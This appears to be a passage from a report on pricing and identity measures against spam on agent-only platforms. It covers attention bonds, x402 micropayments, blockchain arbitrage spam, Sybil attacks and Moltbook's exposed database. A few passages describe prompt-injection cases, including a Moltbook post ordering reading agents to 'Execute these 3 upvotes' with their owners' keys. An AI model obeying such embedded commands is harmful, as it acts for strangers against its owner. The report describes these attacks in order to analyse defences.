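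A flat charge costs welcome and unwelcome senders the same. Loder and colleagues model a market with two kinds of sender and find that a flat charge helps only if it drives one kind out completely. It drives out whichever kind gains less from each message, and those may be the senders that people want to hear from. A bond can cost unwelcome senders more. If recipients keep one in ten bonds from welcome senders and nine in ten from unwelcome ones, a 10-cent bond costs welcome senders an average of 1 cent per message and unwelcome senders 9 cents. Senders usually know what they are sending, so the bond gives them a reason to screen their own messages. It also applies only to first contact, while a flat charge makes friends pay to write to each other.

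A bond can sometimes do better than even a perfect filter, one that costs nothing and blocks exactly the messages that recipients would rather not have read. Such a filter would block a message that is worth 50 cents to the sender and wastes 5 cents' worth of the recipient's time. With a 10-cent bond that the recipient keeps, the message gets through, leaving the sender 40 cents ahead and the recipient 5 cents ahead. However, the bond also lets through some messages that do more harm than good, if the sender wants to send them badly enough. Loder and colleagues derive the conditions under which the gains exceed the losses, assuming that message values are evenly spread and that a message's value to the sender is unrelated to its value to the recipient. These conditions hold in many cases but not all.

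In the same model, recipients tend to charge too much. Suppose sending is free, messages are worth anything from 0 to 10 cents to their senders, and reading one costs the recipient a net 2 cents on average. The best payment for the two sides together is 2 cents, the recipient's average loss. But the recipient gains most by charging half the sum of the sender's largest possible gain and that loss, or (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 cents. Messages worth between 2 and 6 cents to their senders are then never sent, although on average they would have benefited the two sides combined.

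Recipients could also keep the bond for a message they were glad to get. Loder and colleagues give several reasons why they might not. Returning it tells the sender that they want to hear more, and a reputation for returning bonds attracts senders who could not afford to lose them. These reasons are plausible for people who expect to stay in touch, but they don't apply to a recipient who just wants the money. Levine (2008), in *Attention Bonds*, predicted that scammers would trick people into writing to them and collect the payments. He also pointed out that a $2 bond would be a large part of a week's disposable income for someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal. A bond system also needs a reliable way to tell who sent a message, and he argued that once this exists, there are more direct ways to deal with spam.

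Hijacked computers are a problem here too. Lim (2008) argues in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that they may make the scheme infeasible. A spammer who controls someone's computer may be able to post bonds with the owner's money. The spammer can't spend more than the account holds, and the owner is more likely to notice missing money than a slightly slower computer, but the messages will have gone out by the time the owner notices.

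Some experimental evidence suggests that charging changes what people send. Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 study of email postage by Kraut and colleagues, in which senders who had to pay sent fewer messages and chose their recipients more carefully. A charge that rose with use reduced the number of messages more than a flat access fee did. But recipients did not take the postage as a sign that a message was worth reading.

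### When every sender is a machine

A computational puzzle can be useful even on a platform where every account belongs to an AI agent. Email puzzles separated people who sent a lot from people who sent a little, and didn't need to test whether the sender was human. Puzzles can do the same with agents, as long as the harmful ones post more.

One agent on Moltbook posted thousands of nearly identical messages less than ten seconds apart. If each post had required solving a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer 43.2 seconds, the agent could have posted only 2,000 messages a day from one such computer. Unlike a cap on each account, the puzzle would also limit someone running a hundred accounts on one computer, because the accounts would have to share its processor.

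But the owner can rent more computers, so the puzzle amounts to a low price. At Laurie and Clayton's figure of 100 cents per machine per day, a 43.2-second puzzle costs 0.05 cents and a 346-second puzzle 0.4 cents. Computing has become much cheaper since 2004, and Laurie and Clayton already expected special-purpose hardware to lower the cost. A professional spammer would use the cheapest equipment available, while an ordinary owner would use whatever the agent already runs on, such as an old laptop.

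Puzzles would be easier for honest agents than they were for people in some ways. An agent that posts at every half-hourly heartbeat makes 48 posts a day, fewer than the 60 emails a day that an average computer sent in 2004. If each post required a 346-second puzzle, the agent would need about 4.6 hours of processor time a day, which is feasible if the computer is always on. The hourly peaks that worried Laurie and Clayton would matter less. But the agent could no longer hold a quick conversation, because the puzzle would delay each reply by nearly six minutes.

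Agents also face a cost that email spammers didn't, since someone has to pay for the language model that writes their posts. But this cost falls more heavily on genuine replies than on spam. A spammer can have a model write one advertisement and publish thousands of copies, while an agent that reads a thread and writes a fresh reply pays for the model every time. If the operator removes near-duplicates, spammers have to generate a new text for each post, which makes spam more expensive without charging anyone else.

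Reading also costs money when the readers are agents. For illustration, if it costs an agent's owner 0.01 cents to have a model process a post and 1,000 agents read it, the readers' owners pay a total of 10 cents for something that may have cost its author a fraction of a cent. Email spam creates the same imbalance, but with agents part of the harm appears on a bill. An operator could set a fee by estimating how many agents will read a typical post and charging the author roughly what the readers' owners will pay to process it.

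Agents also give spammers a new way to make other people pay their posting fees. To send email from someone else's computer, a spammer has to break into it, but a post with hidden commands may be enough to make other agents repeat its message at their owners' expense. A fee still limits the damage, because an agent has to stop posting when its budget runs out.

The attention bond fits private messages between agents better than posts on a forum. Loder and colleagues designed it for media in which each message goes to one recipient, who can judge it and keep the money. A forum post may have thousands of readers, and if any of them could claim the bond, one usually would, so the operator would have to appoint a moderator to decide. Even for private messages, Levine's scam is a bigger danger with agents, because many of them will write to a stranger if a post asks them to. Loder and colleagues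 also mention the drawback that recipients would face complicated decisions about how much to ask for and which bonds to return, but this matters less if a program makes those decisions thousands of times a day.

### Collecting small payments

Levine objected to bonds partly because no payment system could handle them. PayPal processed about 500,000 payments a day in 2008, and he estimated that bonds on one email in a hundred would have required about a thousand times as many. Card payments were also too expensive, and they still are, since a typical fee of 30 cents plus 2.9% makes it pointless to charge 1 cent for a post.

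Payment systems built for agents have made small charges more practical. The best known is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025. It uses the code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web reserved long ago but which saw little use. Reppel, Caspers and colleagues (2025) explain in *x402* how it works for any paid service, and a forum could use it in the same way. The agent submits a post without paying. The server replies with the code 402, a price and an account address. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and resubmits the post. The server then checks the signature, has the payment recorded on a blockchain and publishes the post. The money is usually USDC, a digital token tied in value to the US dollar. The agent needs no subscription or account with the seller.

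Dautner (2026), in *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*, reports that Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe have joined the nonprofit foundation that now looks after x402. The foundation was entering formal operations in July 2026.

Every blockchain transaction carries a network fee, which could limit how small the payments can be. Reppel and colleagues put this fee at less than 0.01 cents. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, the blockchain where Coinbase launched the system. They estimate that the network fees totalled about $355,583, or 0.26 cents per payment. Intermediaries called facilitators cover these fees for the payers. If they stopped, a posting fee of 0.1 cents would cost more to collect than it brought in, and a fee of 1 cent would lose about a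 quarter of its value. An operator could reduce this cost by combining many small payments into one.

A posting fee also has to leave the sender's control, and the x402 data suggest that this is easy to get wrong. Ling and colleagues found that in 21.2% of the payments, the payer and recipient were the same account or the money went round in a closed loop. Another 63.8% were between accounts that appeared to belong to the same group, though some of those may have been a payment company's internal transfers. Of the $44.1 million paid, only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name. Headline counts, such as the 138.5 million transactions reported in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026), are therefore a poor measure of how much agents really buy. If a forum shared its posting fees with popular authors or the founders of communities, an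 owner could likewise pay the fee from one account and get much of it back through another. The operator should therefore keep the money or spend it on something the sender can't collect.

Owners also need protection, since some agents don't weigh costs. In August 2026 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced wallets that let owners control what their agents spend. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), the controls apply to single payments, not sequences of them. An agent with a limit of 5 cents per payment could still pay a 1-cent posting fee ten thousand times. Payments through x402 are also final, so an owner can't reverse them, and an operator would have to make a second payment to return a bond.

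### Advertisers and influence campaigns

Even a fee that is cheap to collect will only stop some kinds of harm. Suppose a forum for agents is considering a fee of 1 cent per post, and three owners use the forum. All the numbers here are invented.

The first owner advertises a product with 100,000 copies of the same post each month. One post in 10,000 leads to a sale, and each sale brings a profit of 20 dollars, so a post earns 0.2 cents on average. Publishing it costs 0.05 cents. The second owner runs an influence campaign for a sponsor who wants a false claim about a competitor to look widely believed. The campaign uses 5,000 differently worded posts, which cost 1 cent each to write. Success is worth 10,000 dollars to the sponsor. The third owner has an honest agent that posts ten times a day and earns no money from it.

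| | No fee | 1 cent per post | 2 dollars per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser, per month | gains $150 | loses $850 | loses $199,850 |
| Influence campaign | gains $9,950 | gains $9,900 | loses $50 |
| Honest agent, per month | pays nothing | pays $3 | pays $600 |

The 1-cent fee ends the bulk advertising but costs the campaign only 50 dollars. To stop the campaign, the operator would need to charge about 2 dollars per post, and hardly any honest owner would pay 600 dollars a month for an agent to chat on a forum. Loder and colleagues warn about this case, in which the harmful sender gains more from each message than the welcome sender does, so a rising charge drives out the welcome sender first.

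The advertiser may also come back. With the fee, a post costs 1.05 cents, so advertising is profitable again if one post in about 1,900 leads to a sale. The advertiser could reach that rate by choosing communities more carefully, which would at least mean fewer and more relevant advertisements. It could also sell something more profitable. Promoters of crypto tokens, who were behind some of the most upvoted posts on Moltbook, might earn far more than 1 cent from a post that agents notice.

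A fee therefore works much better against flooding, which takes a huge number of posts, than against false consensus, which may take only a few dozen accounts. A bond might not stop the campaign either, because each post could be polite and plausible, and a reviewer who read them one at a time would have no reason to keep the money. For the same reason, Liu and Camp's scheme would soon charge the campaign's accounts the low price meant for well-behaved accounts.

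The operator could instead make the fee rise with volume, so that an owner's first ten posts of the day cost 1 cent each and the thousandth costs several dollars. The honest agent would pay no more than before, and running the campaign from one account would become expensive. But the campaign's owner could divide the 5,000 posts among 500 accounts and pay the lowest rate for all of them, unless the operator could tell that the accounts belonged to the same owner.

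## Transaction fees and automated spam on blockchains

Most of the evidence on charging for email comes from calculations and simulations. On blockchains, researchers can observe how automated senders respond when a real price changes, because programs send much of the traffic, every transaction has a price, and the network's software rejects any transaction that doesn't pay it. Capponi and Zhu (2025) point out in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* that researchers can also count the waste from failed attempts on a blockchain, because each one costs money and stays on the public record, while traders on a stock exchange cancel failed orders for free and keep their spending on faster equipment secret.

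A blockchain processes transactions in batches called blocks. Each block has limited room, known as block space. Some transactions just move money, while others run small programs stored on the blockchain. Gas is the unit of computing work, and the sender of a transaction pays a fee equal to the gas it uses multiplied by the current gas price.

Much of the spam comes from arbitrage bots, which profit from price differences. If a token costs $100.00 on one exchange and $100.50 on another, a bot can buy it on the first, sell it on the second and keep 50 cents, less fees. The opportunity then disappears, so only the first bot profits. These bots are mostly conventional programs, not agents built on language models, but they show how automated senders behave when programmed to make money.

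On Ethereum, the largest blockchain for such trading, bots usually find an opportunity first and then send one transaction to take it. Rollups are cheaper networks that process transactions themselves and record the results on Ethereum, and the main ones here are Base, Optimism and Arbitrum. They generally keep pending transactions private, so a bot can't see the trade that creates a price difference until it is too late to follow it. Bots on rollups therefore send transactions without finding an opportunity first. Each transaction checks prices as it runs, trades if it finds a profit and otherwise stops.

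Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) describes a bot on Base that made 12 cents from one trade and paid a fee of 2 cents. For each successful trade, the bot sent about 350 transactions that found nothing. Together they used around 132 million gas, roughly 650 times what a simple arbitrage trade needs.

### Competing for a fixed prize

Suppose an opportunity is worth V to whichever bot takes it first, and each attempt costs a fee f. If the bots make n attempts in total and all have the same chance, each attempt has an expected profit of V/n − f. The bots keep adding attempts while this is positive and stop when V/n = f, so n = V/f.

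When bots compete for a prize of 1 dollar, they can make about 100 attempts at a fee of 1 cent, or about 1,000 at 0.1 cent, and they spend about 1 dollar in total either way. Raising the fee reduces the number of attempts proportionally, but some spam remains until the fee is close to the value of the prize.

Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026) prove a more exact version in *Timing Games*. In their model, an opportunity appears at a random moment during a fixed period, but the bots learn of it only after the period ends. They can make as many attempts as they like during the period, and the first attempt after the opportunity appears wins. If the bots are equally capable and each responds as well as possible to the others, the expected number of attempts is between V/f − 1 and V/f, although a single attempt at the end of the period would be enough to take the prize. The bots' expected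 profit is zero.

The result does not require many competitors, so it can apply to Base, where Flashbots traced more than 80% of the spam to two operators. But the competitors must be equally good, because a bot with better software can keep some profit. If it does, the bots spend less than V on fees and make fewer than V/f attempts.

### Capacity, minimum prices and ordering

The V/f calculation treats the fee as fixed, but the price of block space depends on demand. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) model this in *Blockspace Under Pressure* with ordinary users, who buy less space as the price rises, and bots, which keep sending transactions until their expected profit is zero. The total prize the bots compete for grows with ordinary trading, which creates the price differences they exploit.

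They start with transactions in random order. If a block contains three attempts, an opportunity worth V is equally likely to appear before the first, in either gap between them, or after the last. The bots all miss it only if it comes after the last attempt. With S attempts there are S + 1 positions, so each attempt earns V/(S + 1) on average. Setting this equal to the fee f gives S = V/f − 1, the lower end of the range that Mazorra and colleagues found.

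The amount of spam then depends on the network's capacity. When block space is very scarce, its price is too high for bots. With more capacity the price falls and bots enter, but blocks are still full, so the bots take space from users and push the price back up. Once there is room for everyone, the price drops to the minimum set by the network, which determines how much spam there is. Without a minimum, the price would fall towards zero and the number of attempts would become enormous.

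In their illustrative example, which uses arbitrary units, bots take a growing share of new capacity. Users still get about 94% of any small addition when bots first enter, at a capacity of 480 units, but only 29% by 1,330 units, where the price reaches its minimum of 20. Each one-unit price cut attracts the same number of extra users, but the number of attempts worth making for bots is inversely proportional to the price, so each cut adds more attempts than the last.

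By the same formulas, doubling the minimum price to 40 would reduce spam by 60%, from 250 units to 100, and ordinary use by 11%, from 1,080 units to 960. Those percentages depend on an invented demand curve, but spam should fall by a larger percentage than ordinary use wherever users care less about the price than bots do. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers stop adding capacity once too little of the next unit would go to users.

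The order in which a network processes transactions also affects spam. If the highest bidders go first, a bot has to pay more for an early position. In the model, this reduces spam when enough of the block is in high demand, but otherwise bots crowd into the cheap positions at the end. Data from Base fit this pattern weakly. From January 2024 to June 2025, the first half of its blocks contained 42% of the gas used by spam, compared with the 50% expected if spam were spread evenly.

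### What happened when fees fell

On 13 March 2024, an Ethereum upgrade called Dencun made it much cheaper for rollups to record their data. *First-Spammed, First-Served* (Gogol, Schneider and Tessone, 2025) reports that rollup transactions had often cost between 50 cents and a dollar, and that the average fell below 1 cent after the upgrade. Across the five rollups studied, the share of transactions that failed rose from about 5% to between 10% and 20%. On most of them, more than 80% of the failures were attempted trades. Bots rarely paid extra for priority and tended to send the same transaction several times instead.

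If fees fell at least fiftyfold, the V/f formula implies at least fifty times as many attempts, so a rise in formal failures from 5% to 20% looks small. But on some networks, most spam does not show up as formal failures. On Base and Optimism, a bot that finds no opportunity usually ends its transaction normally, and the network records a success. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) found that only 0.005% of the largest bots' transactions on Base formally failed, although 0.58% resulted in a trade.

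Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by identifying programs that repeatedly look for opportunities but rarely trade. By their count, the gas used by spam on Base grew 184-fold between the upgrade and June 2025, while other gas use grew 11.4-fold. Lower fees can't explain all of this growth, because Base also greatly increased its capacity during this time.

Flashbots and Solmaz and colleagues separately measured how much of each network the bots used in early 2025, and how much they paid for it:

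| | Flashbots | Solmaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base: share of gas | 56% | 51% |
| Base: share of fees | 14% | 23% |
| Optimism: share of gas | 57% | 55% |
| Optimism: share of fees | 9% | 17% |

Flashbots reported that bots on several rollups used more than half of the gas and paid less than 10% of the fees, though its figure for Base is higher. The peer-reviewed study by Solmaz and colleagues puts the bots' share of fees at under a quarter. The two studies' gas figures are close, and their fee figures seem to differ mainly because they counted different transactions. Flashbots counted a transaction as spam if it checked exchange prices at least four times and moved no tokens. Solmaz and colleagues counted everything sent to programs they had identified as arbitrage bots, including successful trades. Those trades used only about 3% of the gas on Base, but bots tend to pay much more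 for a transaction they expect to succeed. The studies also cover different periods. Flashbots' figures for Base cover a million blocks in February, and the other study covers January to March.

Flashbots develops auctions for transaction order and recommends them as the solution to spam, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But the agreement on gas suggests that it did not exaggerate how much space the bots used.

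Flashbots also found that between November 2024 and February 2025, Base's total use grew from 15 to 26 million gas per second, while non-spam use stayed at about 12 million. This fits the prediction about new capacity, but the pattern was partly specific to those months, because non-spam use started growing again after February. Wang and colleagues found that from January 2024 to June 2026, a 1% increase in Base's capacity target was associated with a 1.64% increase in spam. When Base cut the target from 70 to 50 million gas in June 2025, spam fell by 34% and non-spam use by 24% over the next 30 days.

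Other organisations bear some of the cost. Several services that make blockchain data searchable, including Etherscan, announced that they would end free access to data from Base because there were so many transactions to process.

### Minimum prices on Base and Arbitrum

Base introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it four times by late February. Even at the highest level, 0.005 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency), a simple transfer cost only about 0.04 cents. Wang and colleagues compared spam after each change with spam over an equally long period just before it. The last column below shows what V/f would predict if the prize had stayed the same and the minimum had been the whole price.

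| New minimum (gwei) | Spam | Other use | Spam predicted by V/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | −40% | +9% | no prediction |
| 0.0005 | −55% | +19% | −60% |
| 0.001 | +104% | −6% | −50% |
| 0.002 | +48% | −6% | −50% |
| 0.005 | −20% | −3% | −60% |

The formula's prediction is close for one change and in the wrong direction for two. The most likely reason is that the available arbitrage profit shifted. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, report a burst of new arbitrage opportunities around the third and fourth changes. They also found that the market shrank during the second, so the one good match may be partly luck. The longer trend is more convincing. Spam fell from 27% of Base's gas before the first minimum to mostly below 10% between March and June 2026. There was no comparison with a similar network without a minimum price, so some of that fall may have other causes.

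The evidence from Arbitrum is weaker. Arbitrum doubled its minimum gas price from 0.01 to 0.02 gwei on 9 January 2026, and over the next 90 days spam fell by 23% and other use by 16%. Spam's share of gas fell only from 21.5% to 20.0%. In February, three short-lived programs produced 45% of the spam, which shows how much one or two operators can distort a before-and-after comparison.

Arbitrum already had a minimum price in early 2025, when Base and Optimism had none, and arbitrage bots used only 7% of its gas. The minimum price may not be the only reason, since Solmaz and colleagues point out that Arbitrum also produced a block every quarter of a second instead of every two seconds, handled transactions in the order they arrived and had not increased its capacity.

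Wu and Öz found that as Base raised its minimum price, bots that made many attempts per successful trade tended to disappear if their trades were small, but could stay if their trades were large enough. Among the survivors, the average value traded per attempt rose from 36 to 87 cents after the first increase and from 46 cents to $1.31 after the last. The minimum price therefore removed the least profitable spam, which is not necessarily the most harmful.

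When Wu and Öz presented their results on a forum, a commenter argued that Base should raise its minimum fee tenfold, which would still leave a simple transfer at about 0.4 cents. Wu and Öz agreed that this would eliminate about 95% of the spam, though nobody has tested it. The other 5% comes from bots that find opportunities on their own computers and then lose the race to take them. They warned that this kind of spam might increase, because bots that could no longer afford to search on the blockchain might start searching on their own computers instead.

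### Shorter intervals and a fast lane

Networks can also change how bots compete. On 7 July 2025, Base began dividing each two-second block into slices of 200 milliseconds. The early slices have little room, so transactions that check dozens of exchanges often don't fit. To find out how bots responded, Wu and Öz collected 21.4 million successful arbitrage trades and 986 million failed attempts from June 2025 to February 2026. They examined a sample of each bot's successful trades to see whether the bot chose its route beforehand or searched for one while the transaction ran. Bots that searched made 23% of the successful trades and 95% of the failed attempts.

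The number of these searching bots fell from 782 in the four weeks before the change to 157 in four weeks after it, but their failed attempts rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million. The remaining bots checked fewer exchanges in each transaction but sent far more transactions, about 315,000 per bot each week, up from 72,000. The change had made large transactions less competitive without making frequent ones more expensive. Spam's share of Base's gas fell later, after a few extremely active bots left or cut back.

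The number of bots had already begun to fall in June, probably because a boom in tokens linked to AI agents was ending. But searching bots kept disappearing after arbitrage activity recovered, which suggests that the new timing also contributed to the fall. An operator who counted only the bots that left would have greatly overestimated the change's success.

Since 17 April 2025, Arbitrum's Timeboost system has auctioned a fast lane for one minute at a time and delayed everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds. This is meant to encourage traders to bid for priority instead of flooding the network with copies of the same transaction. Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with similar networks before and after the change and found that duplicate transactions fell and the platform's revenue rose.

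*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion from data that now run to April 2026. Three firms won 99.74% of the auctions, and 30% of the transactions in the fast lane failed. But the failure rate across the whole network fell slightly, from 13.83% to 12.61%, which is compatible with Capponi and Zhu's result. The high failure rate in the fast lane doesn't show that the auction increased spam, since the same traders might have failed more often without it.

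The gain in revenue seems less secure. In February 2026, a firm that resells access to the fast lane began winning about 91% of the auctions, and its former rivals became its customers. With less competition, the average price of a minute fell from between 10 and 30 dollars to less than 6.

### From trades to posts

The ratio V/f applies to an agent-only platform when many agents compete for one reward. Suppose a marketplace lists a job that would earn the winner a profit of 5 dollars, and every bid has the same chance of winning. With a 1-cent fee, owners could send about 500 bids in total before bidding stopped being worthwhile, and the customer would have to pay for a model to read them. A 10-cent fee would cut the number of bids to about 50.

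Most forum advertising works differently because one advertiser's sale doesn't take the whole reward from the others. Each post has its own expected return, so the break-even condition for spam applies instead. Real forums probably fall between the two cases, since readers have limited attention and each extra advertisement makes the others less effective.

The formula fits influence campaigns least well. A sponsor who wants agents to believe a false claim decides how many posts that will take, and the number doesn't depend on competition from rivals. The operator also doesn't know what the belief is worth to the sponsor, and can't estimate it from public prices as researchers can for an arbitrage opportunity. The bots on Base that gained enough from each success carried on despite the fee, as did the influence campaign in the earlier example.

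Arbitrage bots are designed to compare costs with gains. Many AI agents don't make that comparison, so they could respond to a price more slowly and less predictably than the bots on Base did.

Failed attempts can be part of a useful search. Arbitrage brings prices on different exchanges closer together, which helps other traders, and a bot that searches for opportunities will often find nothing. Searching bots were particularly active in September 2025, when two new tokens launched and other bots had not yet mapped where to trade them. Most left within weeks as bots with better information took over. On an agent marketplace, unsuccessful bids can also help a customer find a good supplier, and a fee that eliminated them would leave the customer with less choice. Still, the amount of waste on Base was hard to justify. Over the nine months that Wu and Öz studied, successful arbitrage used 1.3%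 of the gas and failed attempts used 20.9%.

Much of this waste arose because the bots had no cheaper way to get information than sending transactions. Flashbots therefore proposes letting bots see pending transactions inside secure hardware that stops them from misusing the information, and then bid openly for a position. An agent marketplace could use a simpler solution, a free page showing which jobs are still open. Without one, many agents will bid just to find out.

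Blocking failed attempts is less effective if bots still have a reason to make them. Unichain, another rollup, tested a system that leaves out transactions that would formally fail, and Gogol and colleagues found almost no such failures while it was active. But as Wu and Öz point out, a bot can still send a transaction that checks prices, finds no opportunity and ends normally, which the system does not count as a failure.

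An owner can reduce a fee that rises with volume by splitting activity across accounts, but not a flat fee. This matters because operators on Base regularly switched between programs, which made the market look much less concentrated than it was. Flashbots could connect the programs because the largest operators sent profits from different programs to the same addresses. Most forum posts involve no payments that could be used to link accounts in this way.

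## Tying agents to accountable owners

An operator who can't tell which accounts belong together can require owners to identify themselves. Identity binding connects an account to something that its controller can't cheaply replace or disown, such as a cryptographic key, a phone number or a passport. It is a built-in rule, because the server can refuse an account that lacks the connection without looking at its posts. The term covers at least four different claims:

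1. The same key signed both messages. Whoever wrote today's post probably wrote last week's too, but the signature doesn't reveal who that is.
2. The account has one owner. The operator knows whom to contact, though the same owner may have a hundred other accounts.
3. The owner is a distinct person, whom the platform has not already counted under another name.
4. Someone can find the owner and punish them, for example by suing them.

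A platform may know that an owner is a distinct person without knowing their name. It may also be able to sue an owner that is a registered company rather than a person. A valid access key doesn't prove that the owner wanted what the agent did. *When Agents Talk* (2026) lists a Moltbook post titled "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now", containing a command that used the reading agent's access key. Any agent that obeyed would have cast genuine votes that its owner never asked for.

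### The price of another account

Suppose a platform allows each account one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. An owner who wants to publish 10,000 posts a day needs 209 accounts. At 1 cent each, the accounts cost about 2 dollars, so the limit is trivial to get around. At 10 dollars each, they cost 2,090 dollars, which is a real expense.

How long the accounts last matters as much as their price. If the 10-dollar accounts last 30 days, they add 0.7 cents to the cost of each post. If moderators close them all after a day, they add about 21 cents. Fast moderation therefore makes posting more expensive, and this effect is larger when accounts cost more.

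Actual prices tend to be low. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of verifying a fake account by text message. In the year to July 2025, the average was 8 cents with a Russian phone number, 26 cents with an American one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. Verifying the 209 accounts would cost about $54 with American numbers and $1,030 with Japanese ones.

Any rule that counts by account, including free allowances, votes and bans, has this weakness. Cheap accounts also allow whitewashing, in which an owner abandons an account with a bad record and opens a new one. Even a high account price may not stop a campaign that needs few accounts. In the earlier example, 500 accounts at 10 dollars each would cost the influence campaign 5,000 dollars, and it would still gain about 4,900 dollars.

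### Douceur's result

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research named the problem and showed how hard it is to solve without a central authority. Participants in his model know one another only through messages. Each wants to accept only identities that belong to separate participants, and can either test an identity directly or rely on others to vouch for it.

A direct test makes each identity prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a puzzle. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so someone with 50 times as much computing power can pass as 50 participants. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can reuse one computer to create any number of identities.

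Vouching has a similar flaw. If the system accepts anyone with three sponsors, three colluding participants can sponsor as many fake identities as they like. A single attacker with enough computing power can do the same by first passing the direct test under three names. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless participants have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests, conditions he thought unrealistic for a large network.

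An agent-only platform has a central authority, its operator, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out telling owners apart. But an operator who knows owners only through messages is hardly better placed to do so than Douceur's participants. To do better, the operator needs outside information, such as a payment, a phone company's records or a government document, and can then tell owners apart only as well as that information allows.

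### Moltbook's owners

Owners on Moltbook used their X accounts to confirm that an agent was theirs, though *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes this step as optional.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents per owner. Nothing limited how many agents one program could register. Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote on X at the time that his own agent had registered 500,000.

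The average of 88 agents per owner is misleading about who was active. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20,894 agents had posted by 2 February. Of these, 17,745 had a linked X account, which is close to the number of owners that Wiz found. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) first counted 18,651 owner accounts for 22,020 active agents. Most active agents therefore seem to have had an X account to themselves, and most of the 1.5 million were probably registrations that nobody claimed. Luo and colleagues suggest that the site automatically created an agent for each new owner, but that would account for only one agent per owner.

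Zerhoudi and colleagues found the same pattern in March. Of 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, all but eight controlled a single agent. The researchers' conclusion that Moltbook had no bot farms doesn't follow, because X accounts are also easy to create. They found that 71.1% of the X accounts had a default picture and no description, and that the median account had no followers. Li found 167 agents whose names were all variants of "coalition_node", and if one person had linked each of them to a separate X account, that person would have been counted as 167 owners.

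Moltbook's link to X was decent evidence that a claimed agent had an owner, but weak evidence that the owner was a distinct person, and it was almost no help in finding them. Meta's new terms in March made users fully responsible for their agents, but a court can't summon someone known only by an empty X account and a throwaway email address.

### The exposed database

Tying agents to owners also fails if outsiders can take over the agents' accounts. On 31 January, Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database limits what its holder can do, but Moltbook had set no limits. Anyone could read the access tokens of all 1.5 million agents and post as any of them, including those with the most karma. The database also held the codes for claiming agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some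 of which contained keys to other services. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the flaw independently, and 404 Media then reported it.

Moltbook fixed the problem in stages, finishing about three hours after Wiz first made contact. Partway through, Wiz could no longer read the secret tables but could still edit other agents' posts. An attacker with the same access could have inserted hidden commands into posts that thousands of agents would read.

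Moltbook's tokens worked like passwords. The server kept a copy of each, and anyone who obtained one could use it. With digital signatures, the agent keeps a private key and the server stores only a public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. Someone who copied such a database could not use it to post as anyone else. Signatures would not have fully protected Moltbook, though, because an attacker who could also write to the database could have replaced the public keys.

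### Which limits were in force

Accounts of Moltbook's rate limits in its first weeks conflict, mainly because some describe its instructions and others describe what its servers allowed. Luo and colleagues mention a "nominal" limit of one post every 30 minutes as of 2 February, while Li writes that there were no rate limits. Both are probably right, because the agent that flooded the site in those same days could not have posted every few seconds if the servers had enforced the limit consistently.

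Accounts could also exceed the limit on comments at first. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, a cap of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart, began on 31 January. But Li found that four accounts posted 118,199 comments on 5 February alone. That is an average of more than 29,000 each, when 20-second gaps would have allowed at most 4,320. Tighter limits for new accounts followed on 8 February.

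Sources also disagree about when Moltbook introduced the puzzle meant to keep people out. *When Agents Talk* puts it in early February. Zerhoudi and colleagues date it to 25 February, when it first appeared in archived copies of the instructions. Their own data support the earlier date, because 60.3% of posts in the week before 25 February already had the status "verified" and 10.9% had failed. The servers were probably testing posts before the instructions mentioned the puzzle. Even with the puzzle, the site did not establish who controlled an account. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which uses data up to 29 March, reports no way to tell whether an account was run by an agent acting alone, an agent taking directions from a person or simply a person.

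### How much was human-driven

Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to estimate from the timing of posts which accounts were autonomous and which were human-influenced. An agent that posts on its scheduled heartbeat should do so at fairly regular intervals, while a person will prompt it at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. Li classed accounts with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

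In the version of 12 February, Li classified 15.3% of accounts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest as in between. These shares cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, because the other 82% had posted too little to classify. A version from five days earlier, which covered a shorter period and required only three posts, gave 26.5% autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced, so the results depend heavily on the method. Li had no accounts whose true status was known, and in the later version, neither the content of the posts nor the owners' X profiles matched the timing results.

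The test can also misclassify a regular agent as irregular. On 5 February, in the middle of the period Li studied, Moltbook changed its recommended check-in from every four hours to every 30 minutes. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days and then exactly every half hour for another five would score 1.24, which Li's test counts as human-influenced although nobody intervened. Scripts cause the same error. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest long-running agents acted irregularly, in bursts much too fast for a person to type.

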